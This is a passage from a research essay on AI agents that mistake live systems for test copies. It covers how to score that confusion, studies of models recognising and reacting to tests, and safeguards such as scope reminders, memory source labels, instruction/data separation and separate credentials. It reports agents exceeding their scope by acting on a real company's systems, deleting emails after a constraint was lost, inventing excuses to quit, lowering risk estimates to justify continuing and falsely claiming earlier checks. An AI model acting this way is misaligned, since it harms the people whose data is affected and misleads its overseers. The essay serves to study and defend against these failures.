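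**Reading in and out of context.** Instances of Mythos 5 recognised most outputs from its run as real when they saw each one alone, but they had not seen the prompt. The battery would therefore have agents judge each output alone, with only the original prompt, and in the full context. Suppose an agent calls 80% of a live system's outputs real in the first condition, 50% in the second and 10% in the third. The prompt then accounts for 30 points of the fall, and the rest of the run for 40. Agents would also have to judge outputs from copies in the same three conditions.

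### Scoring the answers

Two very different agents can get the same number of answers right. Let *H* be the proportion of copies that an agent calls copies, and *F* the proportion of live targets that it calls copies. *F* measures the dangerous error, which is mistaking a live system for reference material.

The multinomial model from memory research separates discrimination from guessing. Two assumptions make it simple enough for this test. Every item is present in the context, so the model needs no step for recognising old items. And the agent is equally good at identifying copies and live targets, with the same probability *d*. When it can't identify the target, it guesses "copy" with probability *a*. This gives

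*H* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*a*

*F* = (1 − *d*)*a*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *d* = *H* − *F*, and the second then gives *a* = *F* / (1 − *d*).

Suppose one agent has *H* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.35. Its discrimination is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and its guessing bias is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. Another agent has *H* = 0.65 and *F* = 0.05, which gives the same discrimination but a guessing bias of 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. Both agents can identify the target 60% of the time. When they can't, the first usually guesses that it is a copy, and the second usually guesses that it is a live system.

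The two agents also discriminate equally well under signal detection theory, the best-known account in which evidence comes in degrees. The theory assumes that the evidence for "copy" varies from case to case and that an agent answers "copy" when the evidence passes some threshold. Discrimination is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for "copy" when the target is a copy and when it is live. The formula is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the first agent, this is 1.645 − (−0.385) = 2.03. For the second, it is 0.385 − (−1.645) = 2.03.

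The table adds rough 95% ranges, assuming 200 independent trials with live targets and 200 with copies.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, half the targets live | 80% | 80% |
| Discrimination, *d* | 0.60 (0.53–0.67) | 0.60 (0.53–0.67) |
| Guessing bias towards "copy", *a* | 0.875 (0.81–0.94) | 0.125 (0.06–0.19) |
| *d′* | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Live targets called copies, per 1,000 | 350 (284–416) | 50 (20–80) |

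If both agents act on their answers, the first is far more dangerous, because it treats live systems as copies seven times as often. The second treats 350 of every 1,000 copies as live, so it will ask people for permission it doesn't need. If wrecking a live database is 100 times as bad as needlessly protecting a copy, the first agent does about 6.6 times as much harm when given equal numbers of live systems and copies.

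From *F* alone, we could tell which agent is more dangerous, but not how to make it safer. The first agent would become as safe as the second if it guessed differently, even if it read the evidence no better. An agent with a low *d* can reduce *F* only by treating more copies as live.

Jiao and colleagues use the same subtraction in *LaunderBench*. GPT-4o-mini accepted all the well-supported claims and 96% of the weak ones, for a discrimination score of 0.03. Sonnet 4.6 accepted 79% of the well-supported claims and none of the weak ones, for a score of 0.79. In the multinomial model's terms, GPT-4o-mini nearly always guesses "established" when it can't tell how well a claim is supported, and Sonnet 4.6 never does.

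The two database agents get equal scores under both methods partly because they are mirror images of each other. An agent with *H* = 0.80 and *F* = 0.20 also has *d* = 0.60, but its *d′* is only 1.68. It is therefore worse than the other two at telling live from copy under signal detection theory, but equal to them under the multinomial model. Nobody knows which account suits language models better, so testers should publish *H* and *F* along with either score. They should also record "unsure" answers separately, because an agent that is unsure and then checks has done what its owner would want.

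The equal-discrimination assumption can also fail. If copies carry a banner saying "practice copy" and live databases carry nothing, an agent may recognise copies with certainty but never live systems. Two observed rates aren't enough to detect this, because the model would then have three unknowns. Some results don't fit the model at all, because it treats discrimination as a probability, which can't be negative. In the shorter sessions of the delayed word-pair experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, for example, Gemma 3 12B systematically reversed its answers after feedback, giving a *d′* of −0.95.

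With 200 trials per cell, two agents' values of *d* have to differ by about 0.10 before the difference clearly exceeds chance. The full core would take 3,600 runs per agent, and each added manipulation another 400. Even then, an agent that made no errors in 200 live trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would be too high for an agent that deletes things every day.

Taking many judgements from each run requires fewer runs but provides much less information per judgement, because an agent that decides early on that everything is simulated will repeat the mistake. If each run supplies ten judgements with a correlation of 0.3, 200 judgements provide only about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the range for *d* widens to 0.46–0.74. Ranjan and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each session as one participant.

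### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may notice that it is in a test even when live stickers are at stake. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and say which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each company's family of models, the newest did best.

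The answers depended heavily on the question. On transcripts from two benchmarks built from realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the interaction, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about the origin. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark can consist of useful work. Testers should therefore ask separately whether the agent is in a test and whether its target is live, since both can be true, as in the sticker shop.

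*Trilemma* (2026) makes a related distinction when it classifies agents' reasoning. It counts an agent as "simulation-aware" if the agent notices that the environment is simulated, usually because the clock advances with each tool call, but doesn't suspect that anyone built the situation to test it. A test battery could use the same categories, and using a real clock in the tests would remove that clue.

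An agent may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open-weight models. At the best layer, the probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, but the models' outputs showed even weak signs of recognising a test at most 6% of the time. The correlation between the two measures never reached 0.19. The rarity of these signs limited how high the correlation could be, but the low correlation still means that counting them is a bad way to find the affected runs. Written reports can mislead too. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents' reports stopped calling the setting a simulation after the researchers made it more realistic, but other agents still called it one in their recorded reasoning.

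The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which altering models' internal representation of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing statements about being tested has at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. These results can both be right if the internal representation drives the behaviour and the statement is mostly a by-product. Work by Nayan and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting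 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), also suggests that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

Awareness of being tested could have a large effect on how the newest models behave. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites figures from Anthropic's own audits. Internal signals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% from Opus 5.5, 35% from Mythos 5.1 and 32% from Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

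Researchers usually worry that a model behaves better in a test than it would in real use. Li and colleagues note that it may also behave worse, because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences. In the battery, an agent that behaves better when tested would handle even copies with care, which lowers both *H* and *F*, while one that behaves worse would call everything a copy, which raises both. Either pattern would look like a guessing bias, but it might disappear in ordinary work.

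Some agents may recognize that they are being tested while others don't, which creates a hidden difference between runs. One way to remove this difference among half the agents is to tell them truthfully that they are in a test and that the live database holds real people's orders. If one of these agents still deletes real orders, researchers can't attribute the deletion to the agent mistaking the test for a simulation. However, the announcement may make agents more careful than usual.

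More realistic tests should also help, within limits. *SpecOps* (2026) runs agents in a real operating environment because many safety benchmarks use text-only or simulated ones. Testers can also take real conversations and have the tested model write the next reply, but the earlier replies still carry traces of the model that wrote them. In *EvalDetectBench*, which model wrote the original replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like a real transcript seemed, and rewriting up to nine of the last messages barely reduced this effect. A test battery should therefore start from the tested model's own earlier work.

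Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Behavior that arises by accident may be harder to find than behavior the researchers trained in themselves.

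Ordinary work could supply some of the missing live trials. A company's software usually tracks which databases customers are using. Before running each destructive command, the software could ask the agent whether the target is live and compare the answer with its records. The agent would have no staged test to recognise, though it might come to expect the question. The company couldn't plant false prompts or misleading names in its own production system, so these trials would supplement the battery rather than replace it.

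## Which safeguards follow, and how well do they work?

Researchers have tested several safeguards directly on agents: reminders of scope, permission to quit, training on impossible tasks, and labels on stored notes. There is less evidence for making an agent justify an irreversible step, an idea that rests mostly on an analogy with people. Access controls make the wrong command fail whether or not the agent has confused reference material with a live system.

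### Stating the scope close to the action

The reminder of scope that Anthropic inserted into replays of Mythos 5's run worked best when it was the newest text in the context.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

More than a third of the effect disappears after one turn, and more than half after three. Repeating the reminder every four turns would give an average rate of about 58%. Repeating it every turn might keep the rate near 90%, unless the model learned to ignore it, which nobody seems to have tested. It would probably be better to show the reminder just before a risky action. The software could hold any command that deletes, sends or publishes something, show the agent the command's scope, and ask it to confirm. The reminder would then be the newest text when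 the agent decides whether to proceed.

The effect of reminders may fade more slowly for an agent that isn't already committed to a plan, though Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim that there is no access would be false and would give the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.

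Compaction can remove a scope limit. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 19% of users' constraints overall, but 37% of those that put something out of scope. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks which emails to delete and adds "Don't act until I tell you to". The summary omits that sentence, and the agent deletes ten emails.

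The remedy is to keep such rules out of the summary and copy them back into the context word for word. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None broke it while it was in the context. After a deliberately severe compaction, they broke it 30% of the time. When the software reinserted the rule after compaction, which added about 47 tokens, the rate returned to zero. Rules in the system message also survived, because the software doesn't summarise that message. Chen notes that reinsertion can still fail.

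Restoring the true permission to a summary can make an agent ask for confirmation more often. In one set of Chu's replays, the model took unauthorised actions in 16 of 60 runs when the summary contained a false approval, and in four when it contained the true permission. But the model asked for confirmation in 37 runs with the true permission, compared with two with the false approval. Models with the full history asked only twice, so the task itself didn't require the extra questions.

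### A permitted way to stop

Anthropic's internal research model began looking for other targets after its practice machine shut down. In replays, Anthropic told the model that if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by using a particular command and giving a valid reason. The model did so in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

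The agent was less likely to quit later in the run. When replays started from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them. An option to quit therefore seems to work best before an agent has started trying another approach.

The command for ending a task also has to work. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times and failed because of a fault in the test software. The permission to end a task has to cover the right cases too. Opus 4.7's practice target was still running when the model turned to a real company, so permission to exit broken environments might not have applied, but permission to stop if it couldn't finish within the scope would have.

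Letting agents exit tasks more freely will leave some work unfinished. In 19% of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, Mythos 5 made up an excuse to give up. Reviewers can find such cases if agents are asked to give a reason for exiting and somebody reads the reasons.

### Training agents to accept failure

Developers can also train a model to stop when it is blocked. Anthropic makes an ordinary training task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

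The company had a few such tasks ready when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the released version's training. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. It has since compared Mythos 5 with a second model that started from the same partly trained version but got more of this kind of training. An AI grader scored each model's biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10.

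| Version | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Half-trained starting point | 6 | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4 | 4.1 |
| Trained with more of these tasks | 2 | 2.8 |

Mythos 5 improved by 1.1 points on average without the extra tasks, and the other model improved by 2.4 with them. The tasks may explain only part of that 1.3-point difference, because Anthropic had also begun to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions in the released version, which might discourage a model from checking. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other model had the same penalty.

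The scores measure how models argue in simulations, not whether a model can tell a live database from a copy. A team that only uses an agent can't do this training, but it can ask for such results when choosing a model.

### Labels that stay with stored notes

An agent's notes often omit the sources of their claims. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether source labels could prevent the resulting harm. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations, with the same claim in both halves of each pair, for example that the user lives in Seattle. In one conversation the user made the claim, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third party's report. The agent later got a task that depended on the claim, such as updating the user's profile, and was allowed to act only if the user had made the claim.

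The table shows averages for seven models, which received the stored claim in different forms.

| What came with the claim | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Its source, in ordinary words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| A general warning that memories may be distorted | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| A label stating what it may authorise | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The label and the source | 2.7% | 53.9% |

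The general warning made agents equally reluctant to take forbidden and permitted actions, so it changed their guessing bias without improving their discrimination. The labels did improve it. Naming the source in ordinary words helped only a little, which fits Kwon's finding that most models granted access no matter who had vouched for Alice.

The researchers supplied correct labels in that test. In a more realistic test, a model identified the message behind each memory, and the software derived the label from that message's role. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while completed permitted actions hardly changed (139 and 140). Many permitted actions failed, partly because the agent had never saved some claims, which labels couldn't fix. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took 13% of the forbidden actions when it had both the label and the source.

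This is strong evidence about permission but not about status. The experiment's labelling rule gives the same label to everything that arrives through a tool. The shop's agent opened all three files with a tool, so the sample address, the copy and the real database would have the same label. A useful label for the shop would also record which file an address came from, who maintains that file, and when the agent read it.

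The date matters because a correctly labelled note can still be outdated. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while systems that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

A source label mainly shows an agent where to check a note, and a note with a source can still be wrong. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) checked 300 entries from agents' summaries and found that 92% of those with a source were correct, compared with 91% of those without one.

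Labels are also easy to lose in the software. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that a step for merging notes had silently deleted the record of where the notes came from. The developers added an automated test that fails if this happens again.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system based directly on source-monitoring theory. The system stores original text, search cues and factual claims separately, and every claim must point to the text that supports it. It scored 48.3 on a test of questions about long conversations, against 40.7 for the next best system. The test didn't include actions, so it doesn't show whether such a memory prevents an agent from acting on the wrong target.

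### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Models often infer the source of a passage from its style rather than from its role tags, which are part of the text stream. Some designs therefore mark every token. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing the text. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second, learned list that depends on whether the token belongs to the system's instructions, the user's message, data or the model's output. ASIDE, a later design, keeps the usual embedding for instructions but rotates it by 90 degrees for data.

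In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions, where the model should follow it, or in the data, where it should not. ASIDE improved the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models with ordinary markers, while segment embeddings brought no consistent gain. Both designs require retraining the model, and the tests covered only single exchanges, not long tasks with tools.

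*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) describes a newer method that leaves the original model unchanged. It trains small add-ons that alter the model's internal state only where the surrounding software has marked text as "do not execute". Text in a web page cannot create or remove the mark. With the add-ons, Qwen3.5-9B's separation score rose from 24% to 99%, and successful attacks in a test with tools fell from 13% to 0%.

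When the software marked every passage in prompts of 16,000 tokens or more, the model's accuracy on questions about them fell by about eight percentage points. An attacker with access to the model's weights still succeeded on 72% of items. Further training cut this rate to 14% but made the model much worse at copying sequences of random tokens.

These designs address only one of the shop's problems. They could stop the agent from obeying an instruction in the setup guide to empty all tables, but they wouldn't help if a configuration file gave the wrong address for staging, because the agent has to use the file's data. Penman's tests showed a similar weakness when one trained attacker got the model to follow a planted instruction or premise on 31% of items, mostly by using false premises.

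In principle, the same kind of mark could mean "this is a copy", though nobody appears to have tried it. The mark would have to be accurate. When Penman marked code in another language as Python, the model was asked to copy the code but rewrote it in Python instead. An agent that trusted a false "copy" mark as strongly might ignore clear signs that a database was live.

### A question before an irreversible step

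Before an agent deletes, sends or publishes anything, it could have to answer three questions: what is this (status), how do I know (source), and who allowed it (scope)?

The evidence for this comes mainly from experiments on people, some of which found fewer errors when participants had to name a source. The evidence from agents is mixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had given it permission, it conceded that it had none, but its answer to such a pointed question doesn't show that it would have stopped. In the experiments by Edelman and colleagues, models that had mistaken a tool result for the user's words made the same mistake when asked about its source. No one seems to have tested whether these three questions prevent wrong deletions.

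The answers should therefore cite something outside the agent's own reasoning. An answer about status could cite the output of a command the agent has just run, and one about permission could cite a line in the user's request. "I confirmed earlier" shouldn't count, since the coding agent in Woolford and Suzuki's study wrote this about something it had never confirmed.

If some doubt remains, the decision depends on the stakes. Suppose somebody asks the shop's agent to empty the practice database, and there is a 5% chance that the agent is connected to the live one. Let *G* be the gain from emptying the copy and *H* the harm from emptying the live database. The average result of acting is

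0.95*G* − 0.05*H*

This is negative if *H* is more than 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times *G*. For any probability *p* that the target is live, it is negative if *H* is more than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times *G*.

The agent can usually check first. If the check is reliable, the agent empties only the copy, and the average result is 0.95*G* − *c*, where *c* is the loss from running the check. The table uses *G* = 10 and *c* = 0.1.

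| Harm if the database is live | Act at once | Stop | Check, then act only on a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +4.5 | 0 | +9.4 |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | 0 | +9.4 |

In the first row, acting at once is better than stopping, but checking is twice as good as acting. In the second row, only checking is better than stopping.

Even an imperfect check helps. If it misses one live database in ten and never flags a copy as live, the result in the second row is still +4.4. But a check that relies on the same mistaken label as the agent will miss the cases that matter. If the configuration file is wrong, for example, rereading it won't help, but querying the server to find out which database the checkout is writing to would.

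The rule is weak if the agent supplies the probability. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate from 5% to 1–2% when Anthropic asked why it was continuing. Lowering the estimate from 5% to 1% raises the limit from 19 to 99 times the gain, so an agent could get around the rule without learning anything new. A team should decide in advance which commands always need a check.

### Controls outside the model

The simplest control is to give an agent working in staging a password that production rejects. If the agent mistakes the production database, `db1`, for the staging copy, its delete command fails with an error and the orders remain intact. This works whatever the agent believes, because the database checks only the password.

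Kaya and colleagues found that tight permissions didn't stop a staging cleanup from running against production, but in that case the agent's account had permission to run the command in production. Using separate accounts for staging and production avoids this problem, but only if the agent can't find the other account's password, since an agent that gets an error may look for a way around it. Anthropic asks its testing partners to keep the keys to its models outside the agent's environment.

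A second control is to have the system name the environment. The tool that runs database commands could print "PRODUCTION" or "STAGING" with every result, based on the server it is connected to. One reason to repeat the name each time is that plain statements that a target was real deterred Mythos 5 when they appeared in the newest tool output but not when they appeared in a summary. Every environment needs a name, including the copies, because if only some have one, the agent can't tell from a missing name whether the environment is live.

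The third control is verified isolation. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents included a statement that there was no internet access, but this was true only if the environment had been configured that way. Anthropic now wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, and to confirm that the task can be solved. A separate program detects attempts to leave the environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

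Controls such as password separation are valuable mainly because they tend to fail for different reasons than the model does. Suppose an agent picks the wrong database in one deletion out of 200, and the password separation is faulty one time in 100. If the two faults are unrelated, they coincide in one deletion out of 20,000. But they may be related, since a configuration file with the wrong address could mislead both the agent and the person who hands out the passwords.

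Separate passwords don't help when the work has to happen on the live system, as with the shop's test orders. The team can still give the agent an account that can delete only orders marked as tests, and keep a backup that this account can't access.

An automatic reviewer can refuse individual commands, but it is less dependable. Anthropic estimates that the one in Claude Code's auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. A reviewer that reads the agent's reasoning can also repeat the agent's mistake.

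### A procedure for deploying an agent

For a team like the shop's, these safeguards could be combined as follows:

1. Create separate accounts for staging and production. Give the agent only the one it needs, with the fewest permissions that allow the task.
2. Before each run, try to reach production from staging and confirm that the attempt fails. If the agent should have no internet access, test that too.
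3. Make a backup that the agent can't delete, and practise restoring it.
4. Have the tools print the name of the environment with every result, taken from the connection itself.
5. Write the scope as instructions that name the permitted systems and actions. Put them in the system message, or have the software reinsert them word for word after every compaction.
6. Give the agent a command for ending the task, say when it may use it, and test that it works.
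7. Store each note with its source and date, and have the agent check the original before it acts on the note.
8. List the commands that can't be undone. Have the software hold each one, repeat the scope, and require a fresh check of the target and the line in the request that permits the action. If either is missing, the command goes to a person.
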